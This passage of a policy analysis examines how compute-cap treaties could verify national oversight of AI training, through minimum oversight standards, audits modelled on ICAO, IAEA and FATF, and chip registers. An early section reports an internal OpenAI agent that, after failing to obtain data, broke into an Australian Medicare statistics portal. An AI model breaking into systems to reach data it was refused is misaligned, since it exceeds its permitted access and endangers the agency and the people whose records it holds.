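A World Internet Conference report gives a rough idea of how common such gaps are. It assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026. Sixteen had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, seven for resources and the capacity to implement policy, six for registering AI assets and auditing activity, and six for reporting incidents. The assessment covers AI governance in general, so the registered assets may not include chips or training runs. It also leaves out anything governments know in secret. Still, it suggests that writing standards is easier than finding people to check on companies. The three poorest countries in the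 sample were especially weak in technical evaluation.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

In 2026, the Australian government was late to learn that a company's AI system had entered one of its own websites. In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

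Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
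| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

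The Australian government appears to have been truly unaware of the breach. It had nothing to gain from it, and it controlled the server. A government would normally find it much harder to notice a training run in a private data centre, where it has no logs to check. The comparison is limited because a break-in lasts hours while a large run lasts weeks, and because OpenAI is a foreign company that Australia does not supervise as it could a domestic one.

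OpenAI did not know about the breach for much of this time either. Its security team found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a legal duty to report would have removed only part of the delay. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72-hour period in New York's law begins when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make one reasonably likely. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did, but the first 54 days of the delay would have remained.

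The government itself was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. One agency's knowledge can count as the state's, so Australia arguably knew of the breach once staff at Services Australia read the email, eight days before the prime minister's office did. The Australian government now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### At what scale is a denial believable?

Existing reporting rules leave out so much that a government's claim of ignorance has to be judged partly by what it could have noticed without them. How easily it could notice a data centre depends mostly on the centre's size. Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, because they are physically large, use a lot of power, and in many cases appear in public reports. Sites with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult to find.

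A smaller site also takes longer to exceed a cap. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, about 2.5 times the slower estimate used to size Country A's run. The times below are the cap divided by the site's total speed.

| H100-equivalents | Can intelligence services find the site? | Time to 10^24 FLOP (the draft agreement's cap) | Time to 10^25 FLOP (Country A's cap) | Time to 4 × 10^25 FLOP (Country A's run) |
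|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1.2 days | 12 days | 47 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 117 days | 1.3 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 117 days | 3.2 years | 13 years |

A company with 100 chips would need more than three years to exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP, so the sites that are hardest to find pose little threat to the treaty. A government therefore gains most from claiming it did not know about a site when the site has about 1,000 to 10,000 chips, enough to exceed the cap in weeks or months but few enough that foreign intelligence may miss it. A stricter cap widens this range. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a company with 100 chips could commit a violation in four months, which helps explain why the draft would require states to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips.

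Country A's site, with 11,700 chips, is just above the smallest size that intelligence services can probably find. Its government would have trouble claiming that it did not know about it. The chips alone would use as much electricity as 11,700 average American homes, by Scher and colleagues' comparison, and the grid company must have connected the site. A denial would be more plausible if the company needed only 4,700 chips, as it would at the faster speed, or if it split the work among three sites.

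These estimates describe what outsiders can find, but a government has better tools on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding sites of 10,000 chips or more but only somewhat useful at 1,000. They rate chip sellers' records as very useful even at 1,000 chips, and inspections and interviews at 100. A government can therefore still find most sites in the range where foreign intelligence becomes unreliable, if it has the legal powers and uses them. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate all clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day of an agreement and those above 1,000 within ten days, though nobody has tried this plan.

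A government that admits knowing about a site can still deny knowing about the run, and can do so more easily if the site is large. A site with 100,000 chips could complete Country A's run in five days, or in 100 days using less than 5% of its chips while the rest served customers. An official who looked only at the site's electricity use would see nothing unusual.

The company that operates a data centre is often better placed to tell whether a large model is being trained there. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that cloud providers can probably work out from billing information and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, without seeing the customer's code. A treaty registry of chips would show where the chips are and who holds them, but Country A's government would still have to ask the provider about the training run. Country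 A, like most of the jurisdictions above, has no rule requiring providers to report this information routinely.

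## Would minimum standards for national oversight work?

A treaty could set a minimum oversight standard that requires each party to keep certain powers, staff and reporting rules in place. Weak oversight would then be a breach in itself. Country A, with four officials and no right to enter company premises, would be in breach before any company began a training run. Proving the breach would not require finding an illegal training run or showing what the government knew about it.

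The general duty of due diligence does not specify how many staff or inspections a state needs, but aviation has a more exact system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports and publishes a score for each state. It can also declare a "significant safety concern" about a state for poor supervision alone. According to ICAO's *USOAP Results*, such a concern does not necessarily indicate a safety deficiency at an airline or any other operator.

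### What a standard would have to fix

The treaty text would need to address Country A's excuses. To stop one ministry from blaming another, each party would have to name a single responsible authority. That authority should also be independent of the organisations it inspects. South Korea's safeguards centre was not independent, because it belonged to the institute whose president had authorised the undeclared enrichment.

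A national AI authority needs legal powers. ICAO divides a state's oversight of aviation into eight "critical elements": aviation law, detailed regulations, a state authority with staff and money, qualified personnel, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems. The aviation law must give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, personnel and records. An equivalent AI law would let inspectors enter data centres, interview staff, and read training logs and cloud providers' billing records.

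A reporting threshold should sit well below the cap, so that officials hear of a training run while it is still legal. At a constant speed, Country A's company would pass 10^24 FLOP after two and a half days and the cap of 10^25 on day 25. If the company had to report at the lower figure, inspectors would have about three weeks to act before it passed the cap.

Staffing is harder to write into a treaty. Aviation's binding rule, as reproduced in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), requires "sufficient and qualified personnel" and adequate funding. ICAO only recommends that states match their staff to the size and complexity of the industry. Some national regulators use fixed numbers. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial power plant.

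An AI treaty might require one inspector for every 1,000 H100-equivalents in the country, with a minimum of ten. Country A would need 12 inspectors for this company's site alone. At the $150,000 per inspector assumed earlier, they would cost $1.8 million a year, or about 0.5% of the price of the chips.

A ratio like this works only if somebody knows how many chips the country has. A government that doesn't count them can report a small stock and look well staffed. The international verifier would need its own estimate, perhaps from manufacturers' sales records, and the right to audit the national authority in person.

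### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed proposal is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which suggests an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The organization's auditors would check whether a country had written the international rules into its own law and could reliably enforce them.

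Trager and colleagues give an example of such rules that would require licences for models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data centres above a size such as 1,000 chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models. In Country A, the company's training run would be 40 times the compute threshold and its site almost 12 times the data centre threshold, so the state could not be certified unless its law covered both.

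Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Belfield similarly proposes barring states without a certified regime for frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Country A's company would then want its government to pass the audit, because it would otherwise have trouble buying its next 10,000 chips, though the restrictions would do little about the 11,700 it already had.

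A common weakness of international penalties is that governments rarely want to spend political capital on punishing each other. To address this, Trager and colleagues add the option of requiring a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid imposing them. However, such an agreement is harder to start, and the departure of one large market could cause others to drop the restrictions too.

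*The Venice statement and Article IX.* Two other texts contain parts of a standard. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* came out of a 2024 meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It calls for an international body to ensure that states adopt a "minimal set" of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that require action). The body could later also check how states implement safety rules, with access to markets as an incentive. The measures are sensible, but registration and disclosure depend on developers coming forward, so Country A would not learn from them about a company that stayed silent.

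Article IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires each party to have a domestic agency for AI research. The agency must keep in touch with researchers, impose penalties large enough to deter violations, and set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Parties must change their laws if the agency lacks the power to punish. The article sets no minimum for staff or budget, so Country A could comply by giving the job to its four officials. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, but nobody would audit the agency.

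| Design | Who does the monitoring | What the state must require | Staff and budget | Who checks the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | National regulator, or the international body on its behalf | Licences for large models, their developers and data centres | Enough to enforce the rules reliably, with no fixed ratio | International organisation |
| Venice "minimal set" | National AI safety authorities | Registration, disclosure, tripwires | Left open | International body, in time |
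| Article IX agency | New or existing national agency | Bans and penalties for certain research | Left open | Nobody directly |

### How a standard changes the government's calculation

In the model used earlier, Country A expected −2 from monitoring its AI companies and +1.8 from not monitoring. Suppose that the treaty adds a penalty S for weak oversight and that auditors catch weak oversight with probability a. Not monitoring is then worth 1.8 − aS, so monitoring is the better choice when:

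S > 3.8 / a

| Chance that auditors catch weak oversight (a) | Penalty needed (S) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 7.6 |
| 25% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 38 |

Without a standard, the penalty for ignorance had to rise from 10 to about 42. It had to be that large because the state incurred it only 12% of the time, when a company broke the cap (a 30% chance) and outsiders noticed (40%). Auditors can find weak oversight in any year, whether or not a company breaks the cap, so the penalty for weak oversight, S, can be smaller. But if auditors catch it less than about 12% of the time, that advantage disappears, because S would have to exceed the 32 points by which the penalty for ignorance had to rise.

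A standard also works on governments that expect few violations. When the chance of a violation was only 5%, the penalty for ignorance had to exceed 125, but under a standard with a = 50%, S only has to exceed 4.6.

A government can also pretend to comply. Suppose that for 0.5, a quarter of the cost of real monitoring, Country A can open an office with a title and a website but no useful inspectors. If auditors detect the pretense with probability b, this option is worth 1.3 − bS to Country A, and real monitoring is better only when the penalty S exceeds 3.3/b. The penalty must therefore exceed 6.6 if b is 50%, and 33 if b is 10%. Most of the benefit of a standard depends on whether auditors can tell a working inspectorate from a fake one.

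Real monitoring also becomes less attractive if a government is penalized for what it finds. In the earlier variant where inspectors discovered a violation too late and the state still incurred a penalty of 10, monitoring was worth −5. The standard would then need S > 6.8/a, almost twice as much. If drafters require states to monitor, they should probably be more lenient with states that report their own companies.

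### What ICAO's audits have found

ICAO began its audits in 1999 and has since collected data on 187 member states, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, each tied to one of the eight elements. Every unsatisfactory answer lowers the state's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation".

The average at the end of 2024 was about 68% (ICAO's documents give both 67.71% and 68.67%). The three weakest elements were resolving safety issues (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%) and qualified technical staff (63.21%). Asian Aviation reports the same three weaknesses in the 2025 results. Governments do better at passing laws and issuing regulations than at employing people who check on airlines and make them fix problems. A compute cap would depend on governments having staff to do the same kind of checking and enforcement with AI companies.

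ICAO's audits seem to help, or at least the scores have risen. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose by 14.7 points for qualified staff and by 11.8 points for the state's authority and resources (ICAO, 2025). Even so, only 86 of the 187 audited states scored 75% or more. The scores measure how well governments answer the audit questions, and ICAO has no comparison group of unaudited states.

Individual states can raise their audit scores quickly. African Pilot (2026) reports that Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% by April 2026. Its score for airports rose from 57.5% in a 2023 audit to a preliminary 95.16%. The account relies on Nigeria's airports authority, which has an interest in the result. A rise of that size in three years could mean that Nigeria fixed real problems, that officials learned what the auditors wanted to see, or both.

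The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) takes precautions against oversight that exists only on paper. It reviews documents remotely only for questions that don't require a visit, which mostly concern laws, policies and procedures. For everything else, it sends a team. In 2026 it trained more than 110 auditors to assess how governments oversee airlines' safety management, and part of the training covered how to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only formally.

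Its main weakness is its slow pace. In 2025, ICAO carried out 20 activities and recorded seven postponements. Even if every activity had been a full audit of a different state, they would have covered only about one state in nine. In the model, *a* would be about 11% and *S* would have to exceed 35, so the standard would be no better than punishing ignorance after a violation. ICAO's new deputy director for monitoring said in 2026 that the agency needed to explore time limits on old audit results, since a good score may describe an inspectorate that no longer exists.

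An AI body could probably do better because fewer countries would matter. Assuming 30 countries hosted nearly all the large data centres, 20 audits a year would reach each of them every 18 months. The penalty would then have to exceed about 6. Choosing some audits at random would also help, since a government that knew its audit date could hire inspectors a year before and dismiss them afterwards.

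### What happens to a state that fails

ICAO cannot ground an airline. Between 2022 and 2024 it identified eleven significant safety concerns and states resolved five. ICAO reports that nine were still open in six states at the end of that period, some evidently for a long time.

The United States adds its own penalty for weak oversight. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government fails, its airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own codes. These restrictions apply even to careful airlines, because the FAA is assessing the regulator.

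India's experience in aviation shows how minimum standards can improve national oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded India's safety rating in January 2014, partly because the Indian regulator had too few full-time inspectors. The government approved 75 new inspector posts, and the FAA restored the rating in April 2015. Mexico took longer to regain its rating, from May 2021 to September 2023. In both countries, airlines that wanted new US routes had a reason to ask their own government for better supervision. Country A's AI companies normally benefit from weak supervision, but a ban on chip sales to countries that fail the standard would give them a reason to ask for better supervision too.

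*International Atomic Energy Agency.* The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) requires each state to keep a national system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA then checks the state's findings with its own measurements. When it decides how often to inspect, it considers how effective the national system is, including whether plant operators are independent of it. A state with an effective system can therefore expect fewer inspections.

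Applied to AI, this would make weak oversight less useful for deniability, because the less Country A's government monitored its companies, the more foreign inspectors would come. A government might take that seriously, and the penalty doesn't require other states to agree on sanctions. It does require an organisation with enough inspectors. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A national system also doesn't guarantee compliance, since South Korea had one at the time of the undeclared enrichment in 2000.

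### Compliance on paper

Assessments of countries' controls on money laundering offer the clearest comparison between laws and practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, gives each country two sets of ratings. One covers whether its laws and institutions meet 40 recommendations. The other covers how well its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as effective supervision of banks. Trager and colleagues suggest this second set as a model for AI.

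In a 2022 review, FATF found that 76% of assessed countries satisfied its recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% were rated low or moderate on how well banks and other private firms prevented money laundering. If FATF had rated only compliance on paper, the regime would have looked much more successful.

FATF puts countries with serious deficiencies on a public list. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's guidelines. She attributes this largely to banks and investors, who treat listed countries as riskier. The effect was stronger in countries that relied more on international finance. This is good evidence that outside pressure can make governments pass laws, but much weaker evidence about whether they enforce them, which is what matters for Country A.

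The International Health Regulations required every state to be able to detect and report disease outbreaks by June 2012, but WHO let states assess themselves and could grant extensions. By November 2014, 64 states said they had the required capacities, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied. Ebola had meanwhile spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it. Lack of money explains much of this, but states that could afford to comply faced no consequences if they didn't.

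Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, legally requires all states to have effective laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. By 2016, 176 of the 193 members of the United Nations had sent at least one report on how they were carrying it out. The committee that reads the reports has no inspectors and does not rate states' compliance, so a state can pass most of the checks by listing its laws, without showing that it enforces them.

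| Regime | Who assesses the state | What the results show | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Visiting ICAO auditors, and the FAA separately | Laws ahead of surveillance, with scores rising | Published score; ban on new American routes |
| Nuclear | The IAEA, with its own measurements | Depends on the independence of the national system | More inspections |
| Money laundering | FATF evaluators, with separate marks for practice | 76% adequate on paper, few effective | Listing, then pressure from banks |
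| Health | Mostly the state itself until 2016 | 64 states claimed to comply in 2014 | None |
| Resolution 1540 | A committee that reads reports | 176 states had reported by 2016 | None |

International minimum-standards regimes with outside visits and consequences for failing have changed what some governments do, though the evidence is strongest for new laws and new official posts. Regimes that accepted governments' own accounts of their compliance mostly produced reports.

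### Testing whether the inspectors can inspect

A good audit of an AI authority would have to avoid measures on which a weak authority can score well. If the standard counts inspectors, Country A can rename existing officials. If it counts inspections, those officials can visit the same compliant data centre every week. The number of violations found is an even worse measure, because zero could mean that companies are complying or that inspectors are missing violations.

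Surprise tests are harder to fake. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked roughly 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries to set up anonymous companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification. Firms in small tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, the opposite of what the countries' reputations would suggest.

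An AI verifier could do something similar. With a provider's consent, it could start a harmless run just above the reporting threshold and see whether the national authority noticed, how long this took and whether it reported the run. Ten such tests with no detections would be better evidence of how well Country A's oversight works than its organisation chart. Belfield describes a technique that could help national inspectors pass these tests. The inspectors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an unreported run.

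Certification also gives a government a better excuse if it misses an illegal training run, because it can show that it passed the audit. This is fair if its oversight was real and the company deceived it. But if its oversight office was a sham that fooled the auditors, the standard would have made deniability stronger. Treaty drafters could limit this risk by stating that certification is evidence of good oversight but not a defence.

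### Sovereignty

Some governments will object that the number of inspectors they employ is their own business. This is a serious objection, because a minimum standard interferes more with how a state runs its administration than a cap does. A federal country may have to move powers from its regions to the national government, and the finance ministry would lose some control of the budget.

States have accepted minimum standards for national oversight in aviation, finance and nuclear energy, where they wanted flights, banking links or reactors. They have been less willing to hand control to an international body. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, describes the 1946 plan to give a new organisation exclusive control of atomic energy, from raw materials to power plants, which the Soviet Union rejected. The later agreement that created the IAEA left the technology in national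 hands and had the agency check how states used it. A minimum standard for AI oversight would be a similar compromise.

Minimum standards for national oversight may also protect secrets. In the plan by Trager and colleagues, domestic regulators deal with the companies, so foreign officials see fewer details of how a leading developer trains its models. The draft agreement, by contrast, would send American and Chinese inspectors to the training site. A government worried about sovereignty would presumably rather have its own inspectors audited than admit foreign ones to its data centres, though a strict treaty could require both.

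A fairer complaint is that a few states might choose the rules for everyone else. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, has about 40 members but sets expectations for more than 200 jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues want countries without advanced AI industries to have seats on the governing board of their proposed international organisation, which would make its rules more legitimate but may slow its decisions. They would also let the organisation monitor companies for governments that ask. A poor state could then meet the standard without its own inspectorate, and a rich one would find it harder to blame weak oversight on a lack of skill.

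### Who audits the great powers?

The largest AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither country's reporting rules would meet a standard like the one described above, nor would Britain's. All three would be in breach on the first day unless the treaty gave them time to pass laws. The Health Regulations show the risk of long transition periods, so a chip embargo or extra inspections would need to start automatically for any country that still fell short when the period ended.

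Great powers can also ignore a bad rating. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but did not add it to its list of countries with weak controls. The rating helped lead to a 2021 law that required companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the mark in 2024. But in March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

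Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would pay for the technical body, and either could veto its decisions. The body could therefore hardly rule that either country's oversight fell below the minimum standards without that country's consent. If Country A were a close ally of one of them, that ally could also veto a challenge inspection there.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on the United States and China watching each other. Each would run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to pass all its information to both, unfiltered. This is probably a better check on the two powers than any international auditor could be, because each has a strong motive to catch the other cheating. It is a worse check on countries that neither power cares much about, or that one of them wants to shield.

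Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons, and that some states might use a monitoring body to learn about rival companies. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", but they think safety could be a shared interest and agreements among smaller rivals may be feasible.

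The standard would also have a gap, because the certification Trager and colleagues propose covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems that governments build themselves for sensitive uses such as defence and spying. A government could therefore pass its audit, monitor every private company on its territory and still train a model above the cap in a military data centre. It could not plausibly claim ignorance of that run. But a company working on a secret contract might count as either civilian or governmental, and the government that signed the contract would decide which.

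## Would a mandatory register of AI chips make ignorance impossible?

With a register, a government could no longer deny knowing where the large stocks of AI chips were. It could still deny knowing what the chips were computing, which is the denial that Country A most needs.

A compute registry gives a government knowledge of its AI chips because somebody has to record the information. Suppose Country A's ministry has sent the international verifier a return that lists 11,700 H100s, their address and their owner. The ministry can't claim afterwards that it never heard of the site, and other states don't have to use customs records or electricity bills to infer what officials knew. Filing a return also takes less skill than reading training logs, so a lack of experts is a weaker excuse for not filing one.

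### Article V, step by step

Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out a mandatory register for clusters of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, linked by fast connections, or networked by their owner to work on the same task. A company therefore can't stay off the register by spreading one job across several addresses.

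| What each party must do | When | What its government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Find all such clusters and bring them into declared sites | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect | Who holds large stocks of chips |
| File a register with the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, plus serial numbers where available | Within the same 120 days | Where each cluster is and roughly what it could do |
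| Update the register | At least every 90 days | Which companies are growing |
| Give notice of any transfer of chips and wait for approval | At least 14 days before the transfer | Which chips are about to move, and where |
| Keep counting broken or surplus chips | Until the technical body certifies their destruction | Whether missing chips have really gone |

The rule on transfers may be the most useful against deniability, because the government learns about chips before a company can use them. Country A's officials would know two weeks before delivery that a company was acquiring enough chips to exceed the cap in 25 days. Inspectors could also watch the chips arrive, so the ministry would not be the only body that knew.

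The 120-day deadline is less convincing. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need about 100 days to register clusters of 100 chips, and until the second year to register clusters of 16. Even a careful government's first return would therefore have gaps, and a careless government could explain its own gaps the same way. Scher and colleagues also discuss a staged schedule, in which sites of more than 100,000 chips are due in the first 10 days and sites of more than 10,000 in the next 30. Under that schedule, Country A would have no honest excuse for omitting a site of 11,700 chips after day 40.

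### Why the line is at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set the line low enough that unregistered chips would be too slow to train a banned model in any practical time. At the 8-bit precision and half speed that they assume:

- One H100 can in theory perform about 1,978 trillion operations per second at this precision, so about 9.9 × 10^14 at half speed.
- Sixteen chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.
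- A run of 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft requires approval, takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft bans training, takes 100 times as long, or two years.

The margin is smaller for models that existed before the agreement, because 16 chips would reach the lower limit on their further training, 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days. Someone could therefore exceed that limit with chips that no government had to register. Scher and colleagues accept that the registration threshold might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would lengthen the 73 days to nearly five months.

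A looser cap would allow a higher registration threshold. Under Country A's cap of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 160 chips would leave the same two-year margin and exempt anyone who owns less than about $5 million worth of chips.

Better algorithms would shrink the margin in either case. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that produces such gains. A treaty with only a cap and a register would have to keep lowering the thresholds for both, and would eventually cover home computers.

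### Who reports, and to whom

Article V relies on each government to compile its own list, whereas Belfield starts with the companies that make and sell the chips. In the first phase of his plan, every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and sellers report each change of owner to a registry. Belfield thought in 2024 that reports from Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Later phases make the last recorded holder responsible for a chip that disappears, add random audits, and require security features inside the chips.

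A host government has fewer ways to neglect reports from sellers, much as automatic monitors in Chinese cities took pollution readings out of local officials' control. But while the United States and its allies would learn from Belfield's registry that 11,700 chips had gone to Country A, Country A's government might never see the entry. Treaty drafters could solve this by having the registry send each entry to the host government and request confirmation within, say, 30 days. The government would then have notice of the site even if it had never questioned a company.

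The register would also miss Country A's company if it had rented its chips, because the cloud provider would be listed as their owner. *Governing Through the Cloud*, an early case for reporting by providers, argued in 2024 that they should record who their large customers are and how much compute they use. Providers would also check what customers say about their work. If a customer claimed to be training several small models, for example, the provider would compare this with its usage data. A customer can split its work among providers, so the reports would need a common format so that somebody could add them up.

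The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version, which the Board considers technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the chip provider would confirm that it had done so before granting access to the chips. This would add training runs to a register that otherwise lists only locations, but it works best when the provider and the developer are different companies. Country A's company owns its chips, so it would be checking its own notification.

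### What the chips are doing

To find out whether registered chips are training an illegal model, somebody has to account for how they are used. In a method Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs what its chips did, and a verifier checks the log, partly by rerunning samples of the logged work. The operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for an illegal training run.

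Country A's site has 11,700 chips, which provide 102.5 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed for the illegal run, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a run that reaches the cap would use less than 7% of the year's total. To rule out a violation, a verifier would have to trust the log for more than 93% of the site's chip-hours. At the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the verifier would have to trust it for more than 97%.

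Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for checking how companies use thousands of chips over several months. The first three rely on technology. For these, the table gives the readiness of the nearest equivalents in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 such methods. For the other three, it gives Baker and colleagues' assessments.

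| Layer | What it could add to a register entry | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | A protected record of what the chips did | Needs research and development |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | A comparison of that traffic with the declared work | Needs research and development |
| Sensors outside the chips, with samples of work run again | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | Power meters usable now for rough checks; the rest needs research |
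| Whistleblower programmes | An insider's account of the run | Ready, but of unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between what employees say | Simple and well tried elsewhere, but of unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the company did not supply | Possible without the other side's agreement, but hard for third parties to check |

Ansari considers a chip registry achievable in the near term and physical inspections possible now. The methods most important to a treaty, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. The H100 already counts its operations, but these counts are weak evidence against a dishonest owner because firmware can access the counters.

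According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic, think that once the technology exists, engineers could add it to existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. A register might therefore help governments introduce these checks sooner, though it couldn't do the checking itself.

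Verifiers might also not need to see what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections in a data centre so that, for example, groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest. The site could still be used to answer customers' questions, but not to train a large model efficiently. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) over ordinary internet connections.

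### Country A registers the site

Suppose Country A's register also records what each site is for. The company lists its 11,700 H100s with the correct address and serial numbers, and says they are used to answer customers' questions. The ministry forwards this filing to the verifier. The company then trains its model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

With a mandatory register, a government can't deny knowing that a site has AI chips. But its denial that it knew about a banned training run there becomes more believable, because it holds a signed document describing a legal use. Without the register, it would have to admit that nobody had asked what the chips were for.

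The false description can also help an inspector who visits on day 20, five days before the run passes the cap. She finds that a site registered as serving customers is training a large model, so she can report a false declaration. Without the register, she would have no violation to report yet.

The entry might make a careful official suspicious. Article V requires owners to report how their chips are connected, and Scher and colleagues note that training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections than answering questions does. A company that bought the fastest links for all 11,700 chips would have spent a lot on equipment its declared work did not need. It might have an innocent reason, such as wanting to keep its options open, but somebody would have to ask to find out.

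Software could prompt the same question. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but the companies involved were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against disguised work. Suppose 100 sites declare that they only serve customers, one of them is lying, and the software is wrong 5% of the time. It would probably flag the lying site and about five honest ones. The flags would justify six visits, but they would be poor evidence against any one site.

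Splitting the work across three sites would not keep the company off the register. Each site, with 3,900 chips, would have more than 240 times the registration threshold, and the same owner would appear in all three entries.

### Keeping a poor register on purpose

A government that preferred not to know could meet every deadline and still learn little from its register. It could copy whatever companies sent, accept entries without serial numbers because Article V requires them only "where available", or not follow up on overdue updates. An honest but understaffed office might do the same things.

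Inspectors need to check such a register for both false entries and missing ones. They can find false entries by checking a random sample. If one entry in ten were false, an inspector who checked 20 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But she would never find a site that was missing from the register this way. To do that, she has to start from records that somebody else keeps and check whether the chips in them also appear in the register.

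The best such records are probably those of the chip makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign verifiers even for clusters of 16 chips, and suggest that inspectors check samples. With invented figures, the comparison for Country A might look like this:

- Sellers delivered 60,000 H100-equivalents to the country.
- The verifier approved the export of 2,000 and certified the destruction of 1,000.
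- The register lists 52,000.
- The remaining 5,000 are unexplained.

At the speed assumed for the illegal run, 5,000 chips would pass the cap in about 58 days, so the gap is worth investigating. Some of the chips may be in clusters too small to register, but more than 300 clusters of 16 would be needed to account for them all. Smuggled chips would not appear in the sellers' figures for Country A, though Ansari describes work that uses customs data to trace chips through intermediary countries.

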